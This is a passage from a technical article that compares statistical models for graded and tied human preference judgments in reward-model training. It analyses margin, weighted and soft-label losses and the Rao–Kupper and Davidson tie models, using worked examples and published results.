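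In the first part, the probability of each strength is the same at Δ and −Δ, so the strength indicates the size of the difference, which a yes/no label lacks, but not which response is better. In the second part, the strength multiplies Δ inside the logistic function, whereas a weighted loss puts its multiplier outside the function and a margin loss subtracts a number from Δ. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model the same way, as a gate that determines whether there is a preference, followed by a Bradley–Terry choice of direction.

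In the adjacent-category model with evenly spaced slopes, the odds that a "slightly better" grade favours the first response are e^Δ, which grows without limit. In the ordered logit, these odds never exceed e^(ζ₁ + ζ₂). With the thresholds of the running example, they are 2.3 at Δ = 1 and 4.2 at Δ = 2, and the limit is e², or 7.4. This limit exists because, when one response is much better, a judge who finds the two nearly equal has made a large error, and a slightly larger error would have reversed the preference.

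### When a points total is enough

Most sports leagues rank teams by total points, which don't record which opponents a team beat or by how much. A summary of the data is sufficient if, once we know it, the rest of the data adds nothing to what we can infer from the model about the unknown quantities. Bradley (1982) shows in *Paired Comparisons* that each competitor's number of wins is sufficient in the Bradley–Terry model. Firth and colleagues note that in Davidson's model, the sufficient summary is each competitor's wins plus half its ties, together with the total number of ties, which is needed to estimate τ.

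The general adjacent-category model has this property because of the form of its log-likelihood. A judgment with grade k contributes α_k, which doesn't involve the rewards; −log D(Δ), which doesn't involve the grade; and δ_k(r₁ − r₂), which involves both. When we add up the δ_k(r₁ − r₂) terms over all judgments, each response's reward is multiplied by the sum of the slopes that response has received. The grades affect the estimated rewards only through these sums.

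Szczecinski (2026), in *Ranking by points and ordinal models*, proved that the reverse also holds. His lemma states that a points total is a sufficient statistic for skill if and only if the points are constant-sum, meaning that every match awards the same total, and the outcomes follow the adjacent-category model with the points as its slopes. Football's rule of three points for a win and one for a draw is not constant-sum, because a decided match awards three points in total and a draw only two. With three outcomes, the lemma requires a draw to be worth exactly half a win.

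The proof that no other model works has three steps. First, a player can earn the same total from the same number of matches against one opponent through different sets of results. The total is sufficient only if these sets have the same pull on the player's estimated skill, so at any given skill difference, an outcome's pull must be a straight-line function of its points. Second, every match also counts for the opponent, for whom a win is a loss. The two views of the match agree only if the two players' points add up to a constant. Third, a player can earn the same points against weak or strong opponents, so a point must have the same pull at every skill difference. Integrating that pull gives the exponential formula at the start of this section.

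Item-response theory, the branch of statistics used to score exams, already had a counterpart to this result for evenly spaced scores. Szczecinski extends it to unevenly spaced scores and to home advantage.

Threshold models lack this property because the effect of raising a grade depends on Δ. In the running example, changing a grade from +2 to +3 increases the upward pull on Δ by 0.38 if Δ is 1, but by only 0.03 if Δ is −2. In the second case, both grades are so unlikely that they have nearly the same effect. In an adjacent-category model, the change increases the pull by the same amount at every Δ.

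This difference can change the estimates. Suppose two judges give one pair of responses the grades +3 and −1, and two others give another pair +1 and +1. The grades for each pair sum to 2, so the adjacent-category model with evenly spaced slopes estimates the same Δ for both, whatever its intercepts. The ordered logit estimates Δ = 1.45 for the first pair and Δ = 1 for the second.

Sufficiency is mathematically convenient, but it is not evidence that judges behave as the model assumes. It also saves less work in reward modelling than in sport, because a typical response has no long record to summarise. The substantive assumption is how much each grade counts relative to the others. With evenly spaced slopes, one "much better" counts as much as three "slightly betters", and a developer who chooses those slopes sets these relative weights by hand.

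### The typewriter ribbons again

Agresti fitted both families of model to the typewriter ribbon experiment, so we can compare them directly. J. Fleckenstein, R. A. Freund and J. E. Jackson published the data in 1958, in an article whose title refers to the products as carbon papers. Each of the five brands was compared with each of the others 30 times, so we can also rank them by total points. A strong, moderate or mild preference adds 3, 2 or 1 points to the preferred ribbon's total and subtracts the same number from the other's.

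The table puts the points totals and the three sets of estimates on a common scale, with ribbon 4 at 0 and ribbon 3 at 100.

| Ribbon | Points total | Points, rescaled | Adjacent-category | Ordered logit | Ordered probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 131 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 38 | 68 | 69 | 67 | 68 |
| 1 | 20 | 62 | 63 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | −27 | 46 | 48 | 44 | 47 |
| 4 | −162 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

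All three models rank the ribbons 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 from best to worst. The adjacent-category ranking had to match the order of the points totals because every pair of ribbons was compared equally often. The threshold models don't guarantee this match, but their estimates for every ribbon are within four points of the adjacent-category estimate. In the adjacent-category fit, ribbon 3 is clearly the best and ribbon 4 clearly the worst, but the differences among the other three could be due to chance.

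The models also fit about equally well. The goodness-of-fit statistic is 48.2 for the adjacent-category model, 49.8 for the ordered logit and 54.8 for the ordered probit. For ribbon 3 against ribbon 4, the adjacent-category model predicts 9.7 strong and 12.4 moderate preferences for ribbon 3. This is closer than the ordered logit's prediction to the actual number of moderate preferences, but further from the actual number of strong ones.

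In the unit used here, the adjacent-category estimate of the difference between ribbons 3 and 4 is Δ = 1.22. (Agresti reports half of this, 0.61, because his slopes are twice as large.) This estimate implies that the odds that a preference favours ribbon 3 are 3.4 for mild preferences, 11.5 for moderate ones and 38.9 for strong ones. The ordered logit implies odds of about 2.4, 7.9 and 30. The actual counts were 1 to 0, 13 to 1 and 12 to 0, which aren't enough to show which model is better.

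Agresti also estimated the slopes from the data. With the slope for a strong preference fixed at 3, the estimates were 2.32 for a moderate preference and 1.93 for a mild one, compared with 2 and 1 under even spacing. The fit statistic fell by only 2.6 for two extra parameters, and rejecting even spacing at the 5% level would require a fall of about 6. We therefore can't tell from the 300 judgments whether a mild preference is worth a third of a strong one or nearly two thirds.

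How a statistician handles repeated judgments by the same person may matter more than the choice of model family. In a second experiment, 53 students compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi on a five-grade scale. When Agresti allowed for dependence among each student's judgments, the adjacent-category estimate of Coke's lead over Classic Coke fell from 0.258 to 0.182. The standard errors were about 0.09, so the size of this drop is uncertain, but it is proportionally far larger than any difference between the models in the ribbon table.

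### Where the two families part

The close agreement on the ribbons follows from the gradient of the ordered logit. When Δ is near zero, raising it changes the log-probability of grade k at a rate of P(Z < k) − P(Z > k). With the ribbon thresholds, this rate is 0.29 for a mild preference, 0.61 for a moderate one and 0.92 for a strong one, almost exactly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. For evenly matched ribbons, the ordered logit is therefore nearly the same as an adjacent-category model with evenly spaced slopes. Other thresholds give other ratios. Those in the running example give rates of 0.44, 0.77 and 0.95, and an adjacent-category model would need uneven slopes to approximate them.

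This matches statisticians' general experience. Agresti (1999), in *Modelling Ordered Categorical Data*, writes that the two families usually fit well in similar situations and lead to similar conclusions. Chen and colleagues, who used both the Rao–Kupper and the Davidson likelihood in DPO, note that the two treat wins and ties similarly, although Rao–Kupper pushes the rewards of tied responses together more strongly. The adjacent-category model also shares the threshold model's difficulty with the two responses that differ only by a typing error. With evenly spaced slopes, P(+1)² / (P(0) × P(+2)) has the same value for every pair, so the model cannot predict that nearly all judges will choose "slightly better" for that pair alone.

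The two families give different predictions for lopsided pairs. If two ribbons are twice as far apart in merit as ribbons 3 and 4, the fitted ordered logit predicts that 81% of secretaries would strongly prefer the better one, while the fitted adjacent-category model predicts 54%. Conversely, if 81% of secretaries report a strong preference, that share alone implies a gap twice as large as the one between ribbons 3 and 4 under the ordered logit, and nearly four times as large under the adjacent-category model. Both models rank the ribbons correctly, and a good fit on close pairs does not reveal the discrepancy. In reinforcement learning, the choice of family could therefore change what the language model learns from its clearest examples.

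The choice of model also matters when someone edits the grades before training. A threshold model keeps its form when neighbouring grades are merged, but an adjacent-category model generally does not. An adjacent-category model does keep its form when grades are deleted. If a developer removes every pair with a grade of zero, as Wang and colleagues did with HelpSteer2, the remaining six grades keep the same formula and the same Δ. If the developer keeps only half of the "slightly better" grades, in both directions, only the intercepts change. Under a threshold model, either kind of selection distorts the probabilities in a way that new thresholds can't correct.

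## What do margins, loss weights and soft labels estimate?

The hand adjustments to the yes/no loss all assign one number to each strength of preference. The developer subtracts it from the reward difference (a margin), multiplies the loss by it (a weight) or uses it as a target probability (a soft label). Each adjustment defines a loss for every reward difference Δ, so we can work out which Δ it leads to when judges follow a known model.

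The margin and weight formulas below assume that the judge prefers the first response with strength k, where k is 1, 2 or 3. If the judge prefers the second response, the two responses swap places in the formulas.

### Margins set a minimum and no maximum

Meta introduced the margin loss for graded preferences in *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its second family of openly released language models. Annotators picked the better of two responses and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in this way. Its engineers wanted the reward model to give more widely separated scores to responses that differ more, so they subtracted a margin from the reward difference:

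loss = −log σ(Δ − m_k)

They tried a set of large margins (3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest) and a set of small ones (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0). With a margin of 0, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The slope of the margin loss is −σ(m_k − Δ). If the network scores the preferred response 3 points higher, the slope is −0.05 without a margin, −0.12 with a margin of 1 and −0.50 with a margin of 3. With a larger margin, training therefore continues to push the two rewards apart for longer. But the slope is negative at every Δ, so training never pushes the rewards back together, even for the weakest grade.

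In the ordered logit, σ(Δ − ζ_k) is the probability of grade k or higher, so the margin loss is −log P(Z ≥ k) with the margins as thresholds. This would be the right loss if judges reported only a lower bound, such as "at least slightly better". But a judge who chooses "slightly better" also rules out "better" and "much better", and the margin loss leaves out this upper limit. Suppose the network scores a pair 5 points apart and the judge chooses "slightly better". With the thresholds of the running example, the ordered logit loss has a slope of +0.96, so training reduces the score difference. The margin loss with a margin of 1 has a slope of −0.02, so training increases the difference a little further.

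Adding up the probabilities shows the same problem. In a proper likelihood, the probabilities of all the grades sum to one at every Δ, so making one grade more likely makes others less likely. The margin loss uses the probabilities of overlapping events, since a grade of +3 is also at least +2 and at least +1. With margins of 1, 2 and 3 in both directions, the six probabilities sum to 0.87 at Δ = 0 and 2.14 at Δ = 3, and the sum approaches 3 as Δ grows. The loss is therefore biased towards large differences, whatever grades the judges give.

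Meta compared the two sets of margins with the plain loss on its own helpfulness data. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each reward model ordered correctly.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

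Margins raised the average by half a percentage point at most. They helped most on the clearest pairs, and the large margins did slightly worse than no margin on the closest pairs.

Accuracy measures only whether the scores are in the right order, but Meta's engineers also plotted the scores themselves. With margins, the scores split into a high cluster and a low cluster, and larger margins made the split more pronounced, as one would expect from a loss that favours large differences. The engineers noted that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a change and suggested future work on calibrating rewards.

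A year later, Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the decision to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. One possible reason is that a network with more data can learn more about the size of Δ from how often judges agree. The share of "negligibly better" pairs had also risen during the work on Llama 2 as the language models improved, and large margins did worst on those pairs.

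Annotators for Llama 3 still chose among four strengths of preference, but Meta used these grades to filter the reward model's training data. It kept the pairs rated "significantly better" or "better", treated the two grades equally, and discarded the rest.

### A weight of 3 counts one judgment as three

Wang and colleagues, who released HelpSteer2-Preference, moved the number outside the logarithm:

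loss = −w_k log σ(Δ)

The weights are 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and the slope of the loss is −w_k σ(−Δ). Wang and colleagues describe this loss as repeatedly sampling the pairs with stronger preferences. This is exact, because three copies of a pair contribute three times its loss. With a weight of 3, one judge's "much better" counts as if three judges had independently preferred the same response.

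Giving a "much better" judgment a weight of 3 treats it as three votes for the preferred response, which is not the same as one vote for a large difference. Suppose 95 of 100 judges slightly prefer the first response and five slightly prefer the second. The weighted loss is lowest at Δ = log(95/5) = 2.94. If the judges split the same way but all say "much better", every weight is 3, so the weights cancel and the estimate is still 2.94. The weights change the estimate for a pair only if the judges on one side feel more strongly than those on the other. Otherwise they affect only how much the pair counts relative to other pairs when the network cannot fit them all.

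Giving less weight to slight preferences can still be useful. Wang and colleagues argue that annotators make more errors on slight preferences than on strong ones, so a loss weighted this way should be more robust to errors. The ordered logit also predicts more errors among slight preferences. In the running example at Δ = 1, 87% of "much better" grades favour the better response, compared with 70% of "slightly better" grades. But when an annotator confuses the two responses and reports a strong preference for the wrong one, the loss counts the mistake three times.

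Wang and colleagues also criticise the margin loss. If annotators call a response "much better" and the network scores it only 1 point ahead, the margin loss is 2.13 even though the order is right. They warn that this high loss could lead the model to "optimize away from the correct predictions it has made". For the pair itself this is mistaken, because training follows the slope of the loss, not its value. The slope there is −0.88, so training increases the score difference and makes the correct prediction more confident.

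Their comparison of how the two losses treat mistakes is better supported. When the network scores the "much better" response 3 points below the other, the margin loss has a slope of −1.00 and the weighted loss has a slope of −2.86. The weighted loss therefore concentrates training on strong preferences that the network ranks in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 pairs with each loss and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs. Accuracy was 91.5% with both the plain and margin losses, and 92.7% with the weighted loss. When they started from a network already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, accuracy was 92.7% with the plain loss, 93.0% with the margin loss and 93.7% with the weighted loss.

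The weighted loss did better in both comparisons, but the evidence is modest. The result reported for each run is the best RewardBench score among several checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), so the same benchmark was used both to choose the models and to compare them. In the first comparison, the weighted model did better on safety and hard chat questions but worse on reasoning. With the same adjustments built into DPO, the differences on two of the three benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, were well within the margin of error.

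### Soft labels and the binomial model

A soft label replaces the judge's yes or no with a probability. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute its use for graded preferences to Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, a report on the models behind Apple's AI features. Each grade gets a target probability p that the first response is better, and the loss is

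loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

When the label p is 1, the soft-label loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For any p, its slope with respect to the reward difference Δ is σ(Δ) − p, so training raises Δ when the model's probability σ(Δ) is below p and lowers Δ when it is above. For a single pair, the loss is lowest at Δ = log(p/(1 − p)). Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example labels for four strengths of preference, which pull Δ towards 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

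Choosing the labels therefore amounts to choosing the reward differences, and the highest label limits how large they can be. If the highest label is 0.95, the fitted difference for a pair cannot exceed 2.94, even if every judge gives the pair the top grade, so any larger differences are indistinguishable.

Since log σ(−Δ) = log σ(Δ) − Δ, the soft-label loss equals −log σ(Δ) + (1 − p)Δ. The ceiling comes from the second term, which adds 0.05 to the ordinary loss for each point of reward difference when the label is 0.95. *GRAM* (2025) derives this form for label smoothing, which moves every yes/no label slightly towards 0.5, and reports that smoothing was critical in training its reward models.

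Soft labels give a finite estimate of Δ when every judge reports the same slight preference, but the other adjustments do not. If two responses differ only by a typing error and every judge calls the clean one "slightly better", the plain, weighted and margin losses all keep falling as Δ grows. With a soft label of 4/6 for "slightly better", the best-fitting Δ is log 2, or 0.69, however many judges agree.

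That label belongs to a natural set for the seven-grade scale, which runs from 0 to 1 in equal steps of one sixth: p = (Z + 3)/6. If we put these labels into the loss and multiply by six, we get

6 × loss = −(3 + Z) log σ(Δ) − (3 − Z) log σ(−Δ)

Apart from a constant that doesn't involve Δ, the right-hand side is the negative log-probability of 3 + Z successes in six independent trials, each with success probability σ(Δ). This is the binomial model in which a judge makes six yes/no judgments and reports the balance. So with evenly spaced labels from 0 to 1, the soft-label loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to that constant and a factor of six that changes only the size of the training steps. The loss therefore does imply a model of the judge, despite the objection that it lacks one. It is an adjacent-category model with evenly spaced slopes and fixed intercepts.

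The binomial model's fixed intercepts are restrictive. For two equally good responses, the model predicts that 31% of judges call a tie and 1.6% call the first response "much better". In the running example, these shares are 24.5% and 4.7%. An adjacent-category model with free intercepts can learn how often judges use each grade, but training on soft labels cannot.

No other set of seven distinct labels is equivalent to a likelihood in this way, because the seven probabilities must sum to one at every Δ and only the binomial probabilities do. Labels that run from 0.05 to 0.95 correspond to no distribution of grades, although they may still be a sensible guard against overconfidence.

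*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used soft labels to reduce the influence of preference labels that were probably wrong. On ambiguous pairs, soft labels did not help the reward model tell similar responses apart, but a margin helped slightly. The final method therefore combined the two.

### What recent reward models use

Lambert notes that developers have used preference strength to improve reward models, but that no method has become standard. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports experiments with several losses designed to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses, and defines its final loss as the standard Bradley–Terry loss. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences with the same loss.

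Apple seems to have kept its approach in its later report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), which describes a preference loss similar to the previous year's, combined with separate grades for each response as a regulariser (an extra term that discourages overfitting). Apple also found that its graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of the data, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure.

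Margins still appear in teaching material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the margin loss as a common extension, but its formula uses a single margin for all pairs and so makes no use of grades.

### The differences that each loss recovers

Suppose that judges follow the ordered logit with the thresholds of the running example, and very many of them grade each pair. We can then find the reward difference that minimizes the average of each loss. Pairs graded zero drop out of every loss except the soft-label loss, which gives them a target of 0.5.

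At a true difference of 1, the positive grades have probabilities of 24.5%, 25.8% and 11.9%. Multiplying these by their loss weights of 1, 2 and 3 and adding the results gives 1.119. The same calculation for the negative grades gives 0.276. The average loss is smallest when the odds e^Δ equal the ratio of these totals, so the fitted difference is log(1.119/0.276) = 1.40.

For soft labels in sixths, the fitted probability must equal the average label. The average grade is 0.84, so the average label is 0.5 + 0.84/6 = 0.640, and the fitted difference is log(0.640/0.360) = 0.58. The margin loss has no such formula, so its minimum has to be found numerically. It is at a difference of 2.81, where the gradients from positive and negative grades cancel.

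The table gives the fitted differences for true differences of 1, 2 and 3. The last column is the fitted value at 2 divided by the fitted value at 1. This ratio would be exactly 2 if the loss only changed the unit of reward.

| Loss | True Δ = 1 | True Δ = 2 | True Δ = 3 | Ratio of second to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 1.23 | 2.38 | 3.45 | 1.94 |
| Plain, only "better" and "much better" kept | 1.60 | 3.06 | 4.31 | 1.90 |
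| Margins 1, 2, 3 | 2.81 | 4.59 | 6.03 | 1.63 |
| Margins 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1.65 | 3.03 | 4.26 | 1.84 |
| Weights 1, 2, 3 | 1.40 | 2.73 | 3.96 | 1.95 |
| Soft labels, 0 to 1 in sixths | 0.58 | 1.19 | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| Soft labels, 0.05 to 0.95 in equal steps | 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.58 | 2.02 |

The large margins cause by far the worst distortion. They inflate small differences proportionally more than large ones, nearly tripling a difference of 1 but only doubling a difference of 3. Better-chosen margins would not solve the problem. Even with the true thresholds (0.5, 1.5 and 3) as margins, the fitted differences would be 2.47 and 4.40 for true differences of 1 and 2. The missing upper limit causes the inflation, and no positive margin can supply that limit.

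Weights and soft labels both give reward differences that are nearly proportional to the true ones. So does the plain loss, which ignores preference strengths and has nearly the same ratio as the weighted loss. If judges behave as in this example, weights do not improve proportionality, and any benefit must come from something else, such as giving noisy labels less influence.

The capped soft labels look very accurate over this range, but the cap makes them underestimate larger differences. At a true difference of 6 they give 2.76, which is less than half the true value and close to their limit of 2.94.

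### Why proportion matters more than size

Suppose response A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. A reward model gives each response a single number, so the fitted difference between A and C must equal the sum of the fitted differences between A and B and between B and C. With margins of 1, 2 and 3, the best fit for each neighbouring pair is a difference of 2.81, and the two add up to 5.61 (computed before rounding). The best fit for A and C alone is 4.59, so no three rewards can match all three differences.

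The result then depends on which pairs the developer happened to collect:

| Pairs collected | Fitted lead of A over B | Fitted lead of B over C |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| A–C and B–C | 1.78 | 2.81 |
| A–B and A–C | 2.81 | 1.78 |
| All three equally often | 2.57 | 2.57 |

All four datasets have the same judges, the same responses and unlimited data. In the second, the step from C to B looks much larger than the step from B to A, and in the third it looks much smaller. With a KL penalty of strength 1, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of A against B by about 6 in one case and 17 in another, instead of the 2.7 that matches the true difference, and collecting more judgments on the same pairs would not correct this.

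Preference datasets rarely contain all three comparisons among the same three responses. The mix of pairs still matters, though less visibly, because the network connects pairs by scoring similar responses similarly. The reward differences it learns depend on whether the dataset mostly compares responses from equally good language models or responses from strong models with those from weak ones.

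With the weighted loss, the same exercise gives leads of 1.40 for neighbouring pairs and 2.73 for A over C. If the developer collects only A–C and B–C, A leads B by 1.33 and B leads C by 1.40. For soft labels in sixths, these two leads are 0.61 and 0.58. The discrepancies are small, so the main error is an almost constant factor of about 1.4 for the weights and 0.6 for the soft labels, which tuning the KL penalty can correct. A loss that misestimates every difference by the same factor can therefore be more useful than one that estimates only some of them correctly.

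These figures are for one set of thresholds. If judges use the scale differently, the distortion changes, and a hand-set loss cannot adjust to it.

### When is a soft label correct?

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give soft labels a justification that doesn't depend on the binomial model. They require only that the labels be right on average:

average label for a pair = share of the population that prefers the first response

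If 80% of people prefer the first response, annotators' labels should average 0.8, although no single annotator needs to know that figure. Liu and colleagues call this condition "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's 1907 report of a competition to guess an ox's weight. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

A judge can satisfy the condition in many ways. For example, with labels of 0, 0.5 and 1 and a true share of 0.8, 60% of annotators could prefer the first response and 40% declare a tie, or 80% could prefer the first and 20% the second. Liu and colleagues prove that probabilities that satisfy the condition exist whenever the true share lies within the range of the labels, and that every valid distribution is a mixture of distributions that use at most two labels each.

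Labels like "slightly better" don't come with a number, so one proposal is to put one in the annotation guidelines. The guidelines would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response.

Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels reduce noise. The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the average label. Any two labelling schemes that meet the condition therefore have the same expected loss for every reward model, and with unlimited data both lead to the same rewards as yes/no labels. With limited data, finer labels scatter less around the true share. Liu and colleagues measure this benefit with Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of models can fit pure noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that a model will perform as well on new data as on its training data. They prove that the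 complexity with valid graded labels is never higher than with yes/no labels and never lower than with the exact population shares. The theorem does not quantify the advantage.

This result also means that, under the condition, a grade measures more precisely how many people prefer a response but gives no separate information about how much better the response is. Suppose that 98% of people prefer the response without the typing error, although everyone considers the difference trivial. To satisfy the condition, the average label must be 0.98, which gives Δ = 3.89. Judges who express their own view by choosing "slightly better", with its label of 0.75, violate the condition.

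Liu and colleagues say their condition is no stricter than the usual assumption about yes/no labels. The two are the same for yes/no labels, but with more grades the condition also restricts how judges use the scale, and judges who follow the ordered logit don't satisfy it. In the running example at Δ = 1, 73% of judges have an impression in favour of the first response, but the labels in sixths average 0.64.

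Different label values wouldn't remove this bias. In an ordered logit, the average label is a constant plus a weighted sum of logistic curves, one centred on each threshold. To remove the bias, the average label would have to equal σ(Δ), which is centred on zero, at every Δ. This is impossible unless one threshold is at zero, which happens only if the scale has no tie. Even then, the only valid labels are 0 and 1, which discard the strength of the preference. So the condition can hold if judges use the scale to estimate public opinion, as the proposed guideline asks, but not if they grade the size of their own impression with logistic noise.

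Liu and colleagues did not test which of these people do, because their labels came from a model. They took a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs and used the scores of a 27-billion-parameter reward model to compute a "true" probability for each pair. They used this probability to draw yes/no labels, three-level labels (0, 0.5 and 1) or five-level labels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), always so that the labels met their condition. They then trained two small reward models on each kind of label, with five runs each. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent.

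| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain comes from adding one middle level. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the differences were about half a point or less, similar to the variation between runs.

The way the experiment drew its labels makes an improvement likely. For a pair with a true probability of 0.7, a yes/no label is wrong 30% of the time and has a variance of 0.21. The five-level label for the same pair is always either 0.5 or 0.8, and its variance is only 0.02. Human judges scatter more widely, and some choose the wrong side of the scale. The experiment confirms that less noisy, unbiased labels produce better reward models, but it doesn't show how closely human grades resemble such labels.

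In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties, labelled 0.5. Adding ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy, but it greatly improved the predicted probabilities, as measured by cross-entropy against the "true" probabilities. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.693. Without ties, the Llama model scored 1.04 and the Gemma model 6.48, so both were badly overconfident. With 25% ties, they scored 0.33 and 0.60. Ties seem to have corrected the sizes of the reward differences more than their order. The models learned nothing from a dataset of only ties, since equal rewards for all responses fit it perfectly.

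Liu and colleagues prefer soft labels to the Rao–Kupper model, partly because their loss adds no parameters, while the Rao–Kupper model needs an extra one for ties and would need more for a longer scale. But a developer can learn those extra parameters from the data, as Afsharrad and colleagues did with thresholds. The soft-label values are also parameters, and someone has to choose them. The proposed guideline sets "slightly better" at 0.75, while the experiments use 0.8.

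## What does a tie say about the two rewards?

Judges declare ties for different reasons, only some of which imply that the two rewards are nearly equal. Developers can also use ties in training in several ways, and the learned difference between the rewards depends on the method.

### Four reasons for a tie

The simplest reason for a tie is that the two responses are about equally good. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of pairwise preferences. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The annotator had to choose one, but the average reward difference Δ across ten reward models trained on the dataset was 0.003. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models apply directly to this case.

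A judge may also be unable to tell which response is better. Someone who doesn't program may see no difference between a correct function and one with a subtle bug. In the Rao–Kupper model, this judge has a large threshold α. With α = 2, they declare a tie 48% of the time even when Δ = 2. If the developer assumes α = 0.5 for everyone, the Δ that best fits this judge's answers is only 0.88.

A judge who dislikes both responses may declare a tie without working out which is less bad. HelpSteer2's annotators had a separate option for this, "Neither response is valid". Liu, Ge and Zhu used language models as judges, and their prompt offered "Neither" and "Both" as separate answers. The standard tie models cannot use this distinction because their probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, not their level.

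Finally, a tie may occur because the prompt is so easy that both responses are good. In reward modelling this is another case of near-equal quality, since each prompt has its own rewards. It is a problem when ranking chatbots, because each chatbot has a single strength for all prompts. If two chatbots both name the capital of France correctly, the tie pulls their estimated strengths together, even though the question was unlikely to show a difference between them.

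### Four ways to treat a tie

Many developers discard ties. If judges follow Davidson's model, this causes no bias. The model gives the two preferences probabilities of e^(Δ/2)/D and e^(−Δ/2)/D, so among the judgments that are not ties,

P(first preferred | no tie) = e^(Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2)) = σ(Δ)

The denominator D cancels, which removes the tie parameter τ. The judgments that aren't ties then follow the Bradley–Terry model with the correct Δ, no matter how common ties are.

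Discarding ties makes the estimate of Δ, the gap between the two rewards, less precise. Fisher information measures how precisely a large sample can estimate a quantity. If equally good responses tie half the time and the developer knows this rate, discarding ties loses none of the information about Δ at Δ = 0, 11% at Δ = 1, 35% at Δ = 2 and 73% at Δ = 4. Near Δ = 0, the tie rate is at its peak and hardly changes with Δ, so ties add little information. When the gap is large, almost all the preferences go the same way, so the share of ties is the best guide to its size.

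If judges follow the Rao–Kupper model, discarding ties inflates the differences. The Bradley–Terry loss then leads to

fitted Δ = log [(1 + e^(Δ + α)) / (1 + e^(−Δ + α))]

With α = 0.5, this formula gives the inflated values found earlier for the plain loss, such as 1.23 for a true difference of 1. Ties come from the judges whose impressions were closest to zero, who were also the most likely to lean the wrong way. Leaving them out makes the judges seem to agree more than they do.

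Another common treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side, which is the same as a soft label of 0.5. If v is the reward difference in this loss, doubling the loss gives −log σ(v)² for a win and −log [σ(v)σ(−v)] for a tie. Apart from a constant log 2 for each tie, this is the negative log-likelihood of the earlier Davidson model with two independent yes/no judgments, in which τ = 2 and Δ = 2v. Half-win counting is therefore equivalent to Davidson's model with the tie rate for equally good responses fixed at one half, except that its reward differences are half as large.

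The developer can also fit the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model directly. The table compares all four treatments with unlimited data when equally good responses tie 24.5% of the time, as in the running example. To match this rate, the developer sets α = 0.5 in the Rao–Kupper model and τ = 0.65 in the Davidson model.

| Treatment | Rao–Kupper judges, Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 | Davidson judges, Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
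|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | 1.23 | 2.38 | 3.45 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Half a win | 0.94 | 1.91 | 2.89 | 0.75 | 1.48 | 2.17 |
| Fit Rao–Kupper | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.79 | 1.51 | 2.17 |
| Fit Davidson | 1.26 | 2.61 | 4.11 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each response never recovers the reward difference Δ exactly here, but the fitted difference is nearly proportional to Δ. The fitted value at Δ = 2 is 2.02 times the value at Δ = 1 for Rao–Kupper judges, and 1.97 times for Davidson judges. Tuning the KL penalty can correct most of this error, because it can offset a constant scaling of the rewards.

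### Do more draws mean a smaller gap?

The treatments also differ in how much draws reduce the estimated lead. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, considers two chess players who meet 72 times. The stronger player wins 32 games, loses 8 and draws 32. Davidson's model estimates the ratio of their strengths as 32/8 = 4, so Δ = log 4 = 1.39. Half-win counting gives scores of 48 and 24, a ratio of 2, so Δ = log 2 = 0.69. This is exactly half of Davidson's estimate because these results happen to fit τ = 2. The Rao–Kupper estimate is 0.93.

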